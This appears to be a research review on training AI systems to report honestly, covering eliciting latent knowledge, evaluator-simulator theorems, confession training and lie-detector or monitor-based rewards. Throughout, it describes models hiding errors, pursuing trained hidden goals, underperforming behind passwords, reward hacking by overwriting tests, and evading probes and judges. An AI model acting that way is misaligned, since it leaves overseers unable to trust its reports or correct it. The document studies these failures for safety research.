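One proposal is to have a person run the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the footage. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits one, and the observers happen to check for three others and see nothing wrong. A reporter that predicts the observers' judgement gets the answer wrong, while an honest one gets it right.

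The breaker replies with a reporter that predicts what an ideally careful person would conclude after checking for all hundred weaknesses. This reporter would match every label but still fail to report an attack that relied on physics no human understands.

AI assistants could help people learn that physics. But training a network to predict something may take far less computation than training one that can also explain it to people. Christiano and colleagues compare a future system that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. The second could easily be much more expensive to train, so a developer with a fixed budget might end up with a predictor that still relies on facts its overseers don't know.

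A more speculative method searches directly for the changes to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions, and has people adopt them. But the model of the world that best predicts camera footage might not include familiar objects such as diamonds. People could then predict the video very well and still not know how to label the answer to the question they care about.

Better labels force the simulator to imitate a better-informed person, but they don't remove the incentive to imitate. The overseer therefore also needs a way to make training favor an honest reporter when it and the simulator score equally well.

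### Favouring the honest reporter

Several proposals therefore add a penalty or a bonus that depends on how the reporter works, or on how its answers relate to each other. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest for such ideas held at the start of 2022, which drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 main prizes. The centre gave those prizes to proposals that survived the counterexamples it had already published, and then described new counterexamples to them. These are some of the main ideas from the original report and the contest:

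| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | Counterexample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalise complicated reporters | Translating a few concepts may be simpler than modelling a whole person | A larger predictor may need a longer translation, while the model of a person stays the same size |
| Penalise computation | An honest reporter can reuse what the predictor has already worked out | Predicting people's answers to the training questions may not take much work |
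| Penalise reading the later stages of the prediction | An honest reporter doesn't need to know what the final video shows | If a thief first disables the camera, what people will believe is certain before the theft happens |
| Penalise inconsistent answers across cases | A simulator considers each case separately and may contradict itself | It can learn to tell a consistent false story |
| Reward answers that help another AI | True answers carry useful information about the world | The reporter can pass on the information in code, through its choice of false but plausible answers |
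| Require similar answers about similar situations | A simulator changes its answer abruptly when tampering becomes too fast to see | The predictor's internal state can change very little when the world changes a lot |

These counterexamples vary in strength. Christiano and colleagues consider the counterexample to penalising computation relatively weak, because a cleverly chosen set of training questions might still give the honest reporter a large enough advantage. To counter some of the prize-winning proposals, the breaker had to make additional pessimistic assumptions, for example that a reporter could find an efficient way to encode its messages.

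In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. Friedl and colleagues still treated the problem as open in 2026. Nobody has found a method that rules out an evaluation simulator, though the counterexamples don't show that ordinary training will produce one.

### Training on what people can see

The same ambiguity affects actions when people rate them from incomplete information. Lang and colleagues work out what training then rewards. In their model, a person compares two runs of an AI and sees only part of each, such as a log. The person forms a belief about what happened and tends to prefer the run that they expect was worth more. If G(s) is the real value of a run s, and B(s | o) is the probability the person gives to s after observing o, then

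apparent value of the run = sum over all possible runs s of B(s | o) × G(s).

Ordinary training treats the person's preferences as judgements of the real value. With unlimited comparisons, and if the same run always produces the same observations, training favours the policy with the highest average apparent value.

In their example of the assistant that can hide error messages, installing some drivers is worth 1, and the assistant can then try to install a second package. The total becomes 11 if the second installation succeeds, −4 if it fails, and −5 if it fails and the assistant hides the failure. If the log doesn't mention the package, the user can't tell whether the assistant stopped after the drivers or hid a failure.

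Suppose first that the installation works half the time, and that a user who sees no mention of the package thinks the two explanations equally likely. To that user, the run looks worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. This is better than the −4 for an openly logged failure, so hiding errors pays. Now suppose that the installation works only 10% of the time and that the user is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The average values are as follows:

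| What the assistant does | Even odds: real | Even odds: apparent | Suspicious user: real | Suspicious user: apparent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries the package and logs everything | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries the package and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

If the user thinks silence is as likely as not to mean a hidden failure, training picks the assistant that hides errors, although logging them is better. Training favors logging only if the user is more than five-sixths sure that silence means a hidden failure. But to a user that suspicious, stopping after installing the drivers looks like a cover-up. Even when the assistant should stop there, training picks one that attempts a further installation that will probably fail, to show that it has nothing to hide.

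Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation. The trained policy makes people overestimate its results by more than the best policy does, and it looks better overall. They call the second overjustification. The trained policy makes people underestimate its results by less than the best policy does, but its actual results are worse. They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever training picks a policy that isn't the best and the best policy isn't among those that look best. The proof relies on the assumption that the same situation always produces the same observation.

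The proof is short. For any policy,

apparent value = real value + average overestimation − average underestimation.

As in the plant example, a worse policy can look better only if the evaluation overrates it by more than it overrates the better policy. The trained policy is worse but looks better, so the evaluation must overestimate it more or underestimate it less. An increase in overestimation that also makes the policy look better is called deceptive inflation, and a decrease in underestimation in a policy that is also worse is called overjustification.

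The theorem doesn't establish how often training will pick the wrong policy. If people knew the AI's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, their average estimate would be right and the problem would disappear, but people who rate AI systems rarely meet both conditions.

Training can instead try to account for what people believe. Lang and colleagues tested this on four small simulated cases in which ordinary training had picked the wrong policy. When the algorithm knew the simulated person's beliefs, it found the best policy in three of them, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the even-odds case above because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the algorithm can't infer from the person's preferences how much they value each version separately. Lang and colleagues suggest letting people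 question the AI about the things they can't see. That would help only if the AI answered honestly, which is the same problem as in the diamond example.

### When the evaluator makes predictable mistakes

Friedl and colleagues prove theorems about the problem of the two reporters. In their model, an evaluator makes its best guess about the fact in question, then gives the AI a reward of 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 if it doesn't. The theorems are about "robustly capable" AIs, which get the highest possible expected reward in every situation under consideration, even after something changes, such as a wind gauge jamming.

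The first theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable AI is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the AI's best guess about the evaluator's judgement differs from its best guess about the truth.

Suppose the evaluator still trusts the jammed gauge's reading of "no wind", while the AI estimates a 70% chance of wind from the other instruments. The AI gets no reward for answering "windy" and full reward for answering "no wind", so it maximizes its reward by lying.

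Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the evaluator has a working gauge but misreads it 10% of the time, it will accept "windy" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%, so the honest answer still earns more. The danger therefore depends less on how many mistakes the evaluator makes than on whether the AI can predict them. A more capable AI will probably be able to predict more of them.

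The proof assumes that the AI's answer affects nothing except its reward. This is reasonable for a question about yesterday's weather, but not for a report that would cause a plant to be shut down. The result also holds only for "almost all" environments, in a technical sense that leaves out certain finely balanced exceptions.

### When the evaluator makes no mistakes in training

An overseer could respond by training only on questions it can judge perfectly. According to Friedl and colleagues, the truthful answer to such a question is also the honest one if the AI has enough information to identify the right answer and is capable enough to use that information. Rewarding correct answers then rewards honesty.

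Proper scoring rules reward honest answers to questions that someone will score, but the aim here is an AI that also answers honestly when no reward follows. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI trained on an engineer's labels to judge whether pieces of code are correct. Every label in training is right. Later the AI sees code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find. It will report the flaw if it learned to say whether code is correct, but it will call the code correct if it learned to say what the engineer would say.

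Their impossibility theorem covers this case. Suppose the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation, and suppose the training method is indifferent between robustly capable AIs. Then the method may produce an evaluation simulator. The argument has three steps:

1. While the evaluator is always right, giving the most probable answer and giving the answer the evaluator will accept are the same behaviour, so both goals earn the full reward.
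2. An AI that pursues the evaluator's approval in every situation is therefore among the robustly capable AIs that training might produce.
3. In a situation where the evaluator is wrong, that AI gives the evaluator's answer even though it believes another.

More training data of the same kind wouldn't change this, since the two goals lead to the same answers on all of it. But the theorem shows only that the method may produce a simulator. It doesn't give a probability, so it doesn't rule out that the method produces an honest AI nearly every time.

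The theorem also assumes that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so that "Is the diamond in the room?" has a clear meaning for both. An AI that represented the world in unfamiliar terms might have no belief that corresponded neatly to the question, a difficulty that Christiano and colleagues take very seriously. The theorem therefore shows that training on behaviour can fail even without this difficulty.

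### Ways round the theorem

The argument depends most on the assumption of indifference. In the formal definition, a method is indifferent between two AIs if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. Real training methods have tendencies, which researchers call inductive biases. For example, gradient descent usually reaches a solution more easily when it is close to what the system already does. If the honest solution is reliably easier to reach, training can produce an honest AI even though the reward doesn't distinguish it from a simulator.

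Many machine learning researchers hope that a system trained to be honest while it is still simple will stay honest as it improves, because each improvement requires only a small change to how it reports. The Alignment Research Center considered a contest proposal based on this idea and found a possible exception. A predictor might begin to represent the world in a completely new way, using the new representation only a little at first. The honest reporter would then need a whole new translation, and learning it might be harder than predicting what people will say about anything represented in the new way. The AI would then report honestly about some matters and tell people what they expected to hear about others.

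An overseer can look for evidence of whether a real system behaves like this by asking it questions that the usual evaluator would get wrong but whose answers the overseer has learned in some other way. An AI that repeats the evaluator's mistakes fails the test. An AI that passes might be honest, or it might be predicting a better-informed evaluator, as the reporter in the vault example does when it imitates the ideally careful person.

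The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use more than the AI's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, to give feedback on whether an answer matches what the AI believes. If researchers could identify the belief, they could reward honesty directly.

But access to internal states isn't enough by itself. The reporter in the vault already reads the predictor's internal state, and it can still learn to predict human judgement, because all its training labels come from human judgements. Similarly, a lie detector trained on statements that people can check may have learned to recognise what the AI believes, or only what people would accept as true, and these can differ on questions that people can't check.

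## Training experiments that teach honest self-reports

The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues does not show how often ordinary training produces an honest AI. Several groups have looked for evidence by training language models to give honest self-reports, which are reports about their own conduct. Self-reports are convenient to study because researchers usually know what the model did in situations they set up. They can train the model on easy cases and then ask it about something that its instructions or earlier training push it to hide.

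Samuel Marks, whose group at Anthropic ran one of these experiments, distinguishes two ways the training could help. It could correct lies, so that a model tells the truth when asked instead of lying as it otherwise would have. It could also create an honest-only channel, a marked-off part of the output where training has never rewarded lying. The model might still lie in its ordinary answers, but ideally not in the channel.

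The idea of a channel comes partly from reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering. These models often state in their reasoning that they are about to cheat, even when their answer hides it. Marks thinks this happens because developers train the reasoning under different pressures from the answer, so hiding a plan in the reasoning doesn't raise the reward. A separate honesty reward would protect self-reports in a similar way.

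### Admitting wrong answers

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested how far a habit of admitting mistakes would spread. They wrote 770 short conversations from 385 school-level questions, using a right and a wrong answer for each question. In each conversation, the assistant answers the question, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to imitate both of the assistant's replies, so the model learned to give wrong answers half the time as well as to admit to them. The training used no reward, so the experiment doesn't test a method of rewarding honesty.

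The researchers then gave the model an ordinary job and a secret one. In one task, it had to book flights for conference visitors, with instructions to use only American Airlines, at much greater expense, and to keep this strictly confidential. In another, it planned a day trip for a user and secretly sent the user's location to an outside email address. The tasks ran for 20 to 150 turns, and afterwards they questioned the model about its objectives.

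The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted to having a secret objective, while ordinary GPT-4.1 never did. The fine-tuned model falsely claimed to have one at most 1% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of secrets a model admits with the share of its admissions that are genuine, was 0.98, compared with 0 for ordinary GPT-4.1. When asked what the objective was, the fine-tuned model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, and ordinary GPT-4.1 revealed none. Giving the model an innocent cover story it could use made no difference in three of the four tasks.

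The training changed what the model admitted, but the model still completed its secret objectives and evaded an AI monitor about as often as before. An overseer would learn about the overpriced flights only by asking, and the model would keep booking them.

### Why the model had to be wrong first

Training on the wrong answers mattered a great deal. In a variant, Li and colleagues showed the model the wrong answers but trained it only on the second reply. Detection fell sharply on two of the four tasks, and the model revealed no details on any of the four. Marks, who heard of the result before publication, described the remaining effect as roughly zero, a slightly stronger claim than the published figures support. Much of the effect returned on some measures when the researchers added an instruction to answer falsely, which made the wrong answers more like the model's own.

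A likely reason is that GPT-4.1 already judged its previous answers honestly 99% of the time before any training, which left little to correct. Training it only to give wrong answers, with no follow-up question, cut this to 72%, where guessing would score 50%. Training on both replies therefore seems to have created some dishonesty and removed it at the same time, and the removal carried over to the secret objectives. Marks concludes that honesty training works in situations where the model would otherwise have lied. Developers who want to use it first have to find such situations.

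Another variant distinguishes admissions that match what the model believes from admissions that are true. Li and colleagues picked questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten tries, usually with the same wrong answer, which suggests that it believed that answer. They taught one copy to call these answers false, which was correct, and another to call them true, which was incorrect but presumably matched what the model believed. The first copy lost most of its honesty about secret objectives, while the second kept a substantial part. When a model is confidently mistaken, rewarding it for matching the facts may therefore teach it little about honesty, or even teach it to say things it doesn't believe.

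The main weakness of the experiment is that every secret came from the model's instructions, so admitting one also meant disobeying them. The training made the model less obedient. When a developer's instruction conflicted with a user's, ordinary GPT-4.1 followed the developer 72% of the time, and the fine-tuned model did so 61% of the time. Li and colleagues think the drop in obedience contributed to the admissions but probably wasn't the main cause. They also warn that a model may treat an objective it acquired in training differently from one it has just read.

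### Five kinds of lying

For *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) collected Anthropic's Claude models that lie for different reasons. They counted a statement as a lie if the model believed it to be false, whatever the motive.

| Test | What the model does | Why it does it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role pressure | Denies facts it knows, for example as a campaign worker on the phone to a voter | Its instructions give it a role |
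| Harm pressure | Picks wrong answers when the user plans to misuse the right ones | Researchers added no training to cause this |
| Secret constraint | Follows an instruction written in code and denies knowing of it | Researchers trained it to |
| Password lock | Does badly at mathematics unless the question contains a password | Researchers trained it to |
| Hidden goal | Exploits the biases of the system that scores it and conceals this | Researchers trained it to |

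To distinguish lies from mistakes, the researchers looked for evidence that the model could have answered correctly. Under harm pressure, for example, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly when a user asked them neutrally. The password test is less clear, since a model that nearly always does badly without the password may in some sense be confused rather than lying.

For training, Wang and colleagues generated about 10,000 sets of instructions that encouraged deception, such as telling an expert on cars to play down dangerous faults. They fine-tuned each model on honest replies to questions about these instructions or about an earlier lie. The training data didn't contain the answers to the five tests, because the aim was honesty on questions that an overseer can't check.

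The average rate of honest responses rose from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when the researchers also prompted the models to be honest. More training of any kind might have made the models forget how to lie, so for comparison the team fine-tuned them on code, ordinary instructions and web text. The honesty data had a clearly larger effect.

Results varied much more between tests than the averages suggest. With both training and prompting, honesty reached about 80% or more on the tests with role pressure, harm pressure and the secret constraint. It improved least on the hidden goal test, where it reached 36% with training alone and 10% with prompting alone. This test comes closest to asking a model what its real goals are, and Wang and colleagues note that they can't be sure how much the model knows about its own goal. Even so, some confessions were detailed. One model listed its biases towards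 adding chocolate to recipes and population figures to country names.

### Knowledge that a developer suppressed

In three of the five tests, researchers had introduced the dishonesty themselves. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, looked for dishonesty that had not been created for an experiment. Chinese developers train their models to avoid politically sensitive subjects, and the models often give false answers to questions about the Tiananmen protests or the treatment of Uyghurs. They sometimes answer correctly, so they must have at least some of the knowledge.

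The researchers chose 90 questions that tended to draw false answers from a Qwen3 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They compiled more than 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model's answers and asked the censored models each question ten times. They counted a fact as recovered if a model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it.

Fine-tuning on general honesty data raised the share of facts recovered from the smaller of two Qwen3 models from 26% to 73%. Much of the data was in formats that Wang and colleagues had used, but none of it concerned the censored subjects, so the model can't have learned the facts from it. The larger model also improved, but by less. No method the researchers tried removed false answers entirely.

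It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from greater honesty. Fine-tuning on a standard set of ordinary chat conversations also made the models more truthful, though less than the honesty data did. So did filling the prompt with unrelated conversations. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of their best methods work by interfering with the model's ability to hide things. Such methods could still help an overseer question a censored model, but they may fail on a model that hides things more robustly.

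The smaller model's confessions were a poor guide to whether its responses were false. When the researchers asked whether its last response had contained anything inaccurate or biased, it confessed more often after truthful responses than after false ones.

### An honest-only channel

Besides these results on correcting lies, Wang and colleagues tried to build a channel for honest answers only. They added a special label to some questions and trained the model to answer those honestly inside a marked block. Ideally, the model would use everything it knew when writing in the block, but its reasons for lying would not affect what it wrote there.

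Training the model to be honest in a separate block worked no better than training it to be honest everywhere. To distinguish the block more sharply, the researchers trained the model to lie in its ordinary answers to the same questions. They also had it write the block in a different style, as a formal third-person statement decorated with text art. Neither change helped. The models still sometimes lied inside the block, and training them to be honest there also made their ordinary answers more honest, so each behaviour carried over into the other setting. The best result came from combining general honesty training with the special format at test time, which the model had never practised.

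Asking for a separate report without training the model to give one may do even less. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a model with no such training filled in a self-report while writing its main answer, and the report mirrored the answer's prose.

A stricter separation has worked better. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) put the honest reporting in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that can be switched on and off. The adapter is off while the model answers and on while it reviews the answer. Training the adapter therefore can't change how the model behaves towards users, so developers can make the reviewer as suspicious as they like.

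They tested this on a version of the hidden-goal model built on Llama-3.3-70B, whose makers had trained it never to admit to exploiting its scoring system. Half of the responses under review contained the forbidden behaviour:

| Reviewer | Bad responses caught | Clean responses passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model itself, before training | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
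| The model with its honest adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The gap between the last two rows is notable because the biases were fictional, so an outside reviewer could only judge whether a response looked odd. The adapter often named the particular bias, even though neither version of its training data included those biases as examples to report. It therefore seems to have drawn on what the model had learned.

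Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and report results from the best of several ways of asking for the review. The even split of good and bad responses also makes the method look better. If only one response in a hundred were bad, the adapter would catch nearly all of the bad ones, but about five out of six of its alarms would be false. The main comparison is with an untrained model and an outside reviewer, so it doesn't show whether training the model's main parameters on the same data would have worked as well.

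### A reward for confessing

OpenAI's confession training, which Joglekar and colleagues described in December 2025, is the most direct trial so far of a separate honesty reward. A model can admit to cheating and still keep its task reward. After some of its answers, the model receives a request for a confession. It lists the stated and implied instructions and constraints that its answer should have met, analyses whether the answer met them and mentions anything it is unsure about. Another model scores the confession for accuracy.

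This is designed to meet all three conditions for separation during training. But the third condition, that the report doesn't affect the model's later prospects, may fail once developers act on what models confess.

The researchers added confessions at random across OpenAI's ordinary reinforcement learning tasks instead of building special traps. They then tested the model in unfamiliar situations where models sometimes cheat, make things up or underperform on purpose. A second judge, with different instructions, checked whether the confession mentioned the particular fault. GPT-5-Thinking already confessed fairly well before this training, and improved modestly with it.

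One experiment trained a model on a task that required a certain number of words in each line. A weak judge scored the answers. At first, the judge detected about half of the answers with wrong word counts, but that share fell as the model learned to trick it. Over the same period, the share of these answers that the model confessed to rose to 100%, even though the model was still earning reward by cheating.

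### More honest or more thorough?

Marks wasn't convinced that confession training had made the model more honest. The tests gave it opportunities to misbehave but no clear reason to lie about it afterwards. The OpenAI researchers examined faults the model had failed to confess and found no deliberate omissions before or after training, only confusion and ambiguous cases. If the model wasn't lying before training, the result with GPT-4.1 suggests that honesty training had little to correct. Marks's best guess was that the confessions had become more thorough.

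Boaz Barak and Gabe Wu, two of the researchers behind the work, accepted part of this. They pointed out that the judge in the tests had different instructions from the one in training, so the model had probably not just learned what one judge rewarded. But Wu also reported that the training judge tended to favor longer confessions, which are more likely to mention any given fault. On some tests, the trained model confessed slightly more often to things it hadn't done. Rewarding admissions too heavily can make false confessions much more common. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) rewarded two coding models for proving that a program had a bug, and when the reward was too large, the models called about half of all correct programs buggy.

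Wu argued that trying harder to find the truth comes close to honesty for most purposes, and an overseer benefits from both. But a model that checks its work more carefully and finds a fault it had missed becomes more truthful without becoming more honest. Thoroughness also doesn't protect against a model that knows what it did and tries to hide it.

The word-count experiment could have helped to settle this, but the researchers hadn't run it without the confession reward. If confessions would have risen to 100% anyway, the reward didn't cause the rise. Wu expected confessions to be much less accurate without the reward, while Barak expected their accuracy to stay flat. Marks expected it not to fall and thought it might even rise, because in some unpublished experiments models that learned to cheat at coding also seemed to get better at recognising cheating. Barak and Marks therefore agreed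 that learning to cheat wouldn't by itself make a model start lying about its cheating. They disagreed mainly about whether confessions would improve without a reward.

Marks wanted two further tests. One would ask for the confession as an ordinary follow-up question, to see whether the special format had created a channel at all. The other would use a setting where an untrained model lies when it confesses. Barak preferred to use much more confession training and see whether the effect became unmistakable, rather than teach a model to lie and then train the lie away. He was cautiously optimistic about an honest-only channel. Marks was also optimistic, but thought nobody had yet clearly made it work.

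### Rewarding honesty inside the answer

OpenAI has also tried rewarding honesty without a separate report. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations about subjects such as health, law and business. Each conversation tested one of 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and willingness to express uncertainty. The reward depended on how well the answer itself showed the trait. In a science conversation, for example, a truthful answer might have to separate what somebody measured from what they assumed.

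The new model did better than a model with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 tests that other researchers or teams had built independently. Its average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The tests it did better on included two public tests of honesty and deception, one of which was MASK, the source of the role-pressure test. It did significantly worse on three tests.

Jagadeesh and colleagues ran a control of the kind the word-count experiment lacked. They trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for traits improved on seven. The conversations alone therefore don't explain the gains.

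Caution explains some of the benefits. The model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. It still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused. The benefits also carried over to other subjects. A model that practised the traits only in conversations about health became less deceptive in its written reasoning and cheated much less on impossible coding tasks.

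Like the comparison by Wang and colleagues, this suggests that a developer can improve self-reports a good deal by making a model more honest in general. But the 15 traits were trained together, so it's unclear how much the honesty traits contributed, and nobody has compared this training directly with confessions. The incentives also differ from those in confession training, because a single score covers the whole answer. In the other 95% of the training, that score doesn't specifically protect a model that admits to a failure, so a model that can score higher by hiding its cheating may still learn to hide it there, which is the problem confession training is meant to address.

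### Behaviour that the model doesn't know about

All of these methods assume that the model knows what to report. That is reasonable for a secret instruction it has just read, but less so for a habit it picked up in training. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to teach models to describe such habits. They gave known habits, such as adding mistakes when asked to fix spelling, to several hundred copies of a model, and trained one shared adapter to make each copy describe its own.

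The adapter also worked on models that were not used to train it. An AI investigator tried to identify the hidden behaviour of 56 models whose makers had trained them not to confess, and succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. With the adapter, the Llama model that had the hidden goal disclosed 16 of its 52 biases, compared with 2 when the researchers simply asked. But it never disclosed the goal behind them all, which was to get high scores from its scoring system, so an overseer would have had to guess the cause.

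In later tests, success depended heavily on the model. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried the shared adapter on models with seven different hidden behaviours. It produced a correct report every time for some models and never for others. Where it failed, more than 95% of the time the models described behaviours they didn't have. Separate adapters for each model, trained using that model's own fine-tuning data, detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of invented ones. An outside overseer may not have access to that data.

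Some models invent faults without any adapter. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B, the model used in the main shared-adapter experiments, falsely confessed to four traits in 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two newer Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time. Models can also fail to report faults they do have. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) studied models that had become broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning, and found that their self-descriptions didn't always match their behaviour.

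Ordinary models may have little special knowledge of themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would do things like give in to pressure or misuse a tool, then measured how often they did. The correlation between the predictions and the behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions, but they did just as well, at 0.28, when asked about capable AI agents in general instead of themselves. Fine-tuning a model on its own record taught it to make some predictions that didn't transfer broadly, and the training also changed the behaviour the model was trying to predict.

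## Training experiments that use lie detectors or other models as the check

Researchers could train models to give honest self-reports because they already knew the right answers. When an overseer can't check the answers directly, it could use a detector that looks for signs of lying in the model's internal activity, or compare the model's answers with what other models report. Both checks are imperfect, so training may teach the model to pass them instead of making it honest.

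### Sending suspect answers to a better reviewer

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Most lie detectors are probes, which are simple formulas that researchers fit to activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the idea with a toy network of three neurons. If their average activity is 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when the subject is cats, those numbers define a direction, and later activity in that direction suggests that the subject is cats. A lie detector uses a direction that separates lies from true statements.

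In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) use a lie detector to decide which answers to review carefully. In their setup, cheap reviewers prefer a lie to the truth when they don't notice the lie, and expensive reviewers always notice. The researchers train the detector on a small set of answers labeled by the expensive reviewers. The detector then screens all the other answers and sends the suspicious ones to an expensive reviewer.

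Cundy and Gleave simulated the reviewers. A true answer was worth 1, a lie that the detector caught −1, and a lie that it missed 2. By the paper's formula, a reviewer prefers a missed lie to a true answer 73% of the time and a caught lie to a true answer 12% of the time, although the text gives 5% for caught lies. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that the best policy under this scheme is to lie without getting caught, and they wanted to know when training would find that policy.

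The DolusChat dataset has about 65,000 examples. Each contains several facts given to an assistant, a question about at least one of them, a true answer and a false one. In one example, an app's log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The false answer is that nothing has, and that usage is up 12%. An answer counts as deceptive only if it contradicts what the assistant has been told, so ignorance can't explain a deceptive answer.

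The researchers trained the detector on 5% of the data and used the rest mainly to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, in two ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on the fixed pairs of answers. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, and a second model trained on the reviewers' choices scores them. With GRPO, Llama can therefore try different lies and learn which ones score well.

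### What decided between honesty and evasion

On 100 test questions, three of the trained models lied at very different rates:

| Training method | Lies the detector catches | Answers that are lies after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the lying rate rose abruptly to more than 85% of answers once the detector caught fewer than about 70 to 75% of lies, and nearly all of these lies got past the detector used in training. With DPO, the lying rate rose gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. This is close to what would happen if the model copied how often reviewers preferred lies, without learning which lies escape detection.

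The abrupt change happens at a higher detection rate than a simple calculation predicts. If the detector catches a share q of the lies in the dataset, a lie like those earns 2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q on average, and the truth earns 1. Lying should earn more than the truth only when q is below a third. At a detection rate of 70%, such a lie earns −0.1, but the model still lied because it had learned to tell lies that the detector missed. The rule for scaling penalties to the chance of detection depends on the overseer knowing that chance, but here training lowered it.

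In this experiment, the detector caught about 68% of lies with false alarms on 0.1% of true answers. Allowing false alarms on only 1% of true answers raised the detection rate to about 91%. But the test examples closely resembled the detector's training examples, which wouldn't be true of unfamiliar lies.

The third influence was KL regularisation, a penalty that grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those of the starting model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought the rate of lying towards zero, and a weak one led to undetected lies about 90% of the time. At one very weak setting, every answer followed a template that began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest". The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies. The starting model was already fairly honest, so the penalty probably worked by keeping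 it that way.

A frozen copy of the original model read each answer, and the detector examined the copy's activations rather than those of the model in training. This stopped the model in training from evading detection by representing its lies differently, but it also meant that the verdict depended only on the words of the answer. The training feedback was therefore still based on behaviour alone, which the impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues covers.

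Many of the lies that got past the detector still scored higher than honest answers, so a stricter threshold could have caught them but would also have raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping some additional monitoring out of training to check for this kind of adaptation.

It is unclear whether the method would work for much more capable models. Detectors tend to improve as models grow, but larger models also learn from fewer examples, so a small number of successful lies might be enough to teach them to lie. One result fits this concern: GRPO generally produced more lying when the scoring model had access to the true rewards. Developers of reasoning models also tend to use weaker drift penalties than those in this experiment.

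### Putting the monitor's verdict into the reward

A developer can also subtract points directly whenever a monitor flags an answer. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, with ten training runs per setup. They built three tasks with loopholes. The model could overwrite the function that tested its program in a coding task, agree with a patient's wrong guess in a medical task, and make up facts in a biography task. One monitor was a probe on the activations of the model being trained, not of a frozen copy. The other was a much larger language model that judged the answers.

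In most runs on the coding task, the model learned to cheat despite either penalty. It first cheated in ways that the probe already missed. Later, once cheating was common, its activations shifted so that the probe scored cheating lower than it would have scored the same text in the original model. Training can therefore undermine a probe on the live model by changing the activations it reads, a problem that the frozen copy avoids.

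The penalty meant to stop cheating encouraged the model to write misleading reports that made its cheating look innocent to the judge. Among cheating answers, the share with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5% without a monitor to 29% with the judge, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%, with some printing "All tests passed!"

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. At 70% or 90% accuracy, these monitors did at least as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy. With the 90% monitor, cheating earned an average reward of about 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for attempting the problem, and no trick could improve the odds of cheating getting past the monitor. This fits Friedl and colleagues' argument that an AI learns to exploit an evaluator's mistakes when they are predictable but not when they are random.

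The penalty also had to be the right size. If it was small or rare, the model still cheated. If it dominated the reward, training mainly rewarded lowering the monitor's score. In the most extreme setup, which doubled the weight and made the penalty proportional to the probe's score, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs, while its activations shifted away from what the probe detected.

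Dropping flagged answers from training, instead of penalising them, prevented this shift in the activations. The model still cheated in ways that the probe missed, and dropping answers didn't help when the judge was the check. A more capable judge did help, though all the judges had looked about equally accurate before training. With the best judge, the model solved 19.4% of the problems without cheating after training, compared with 12.7% with the original judge.

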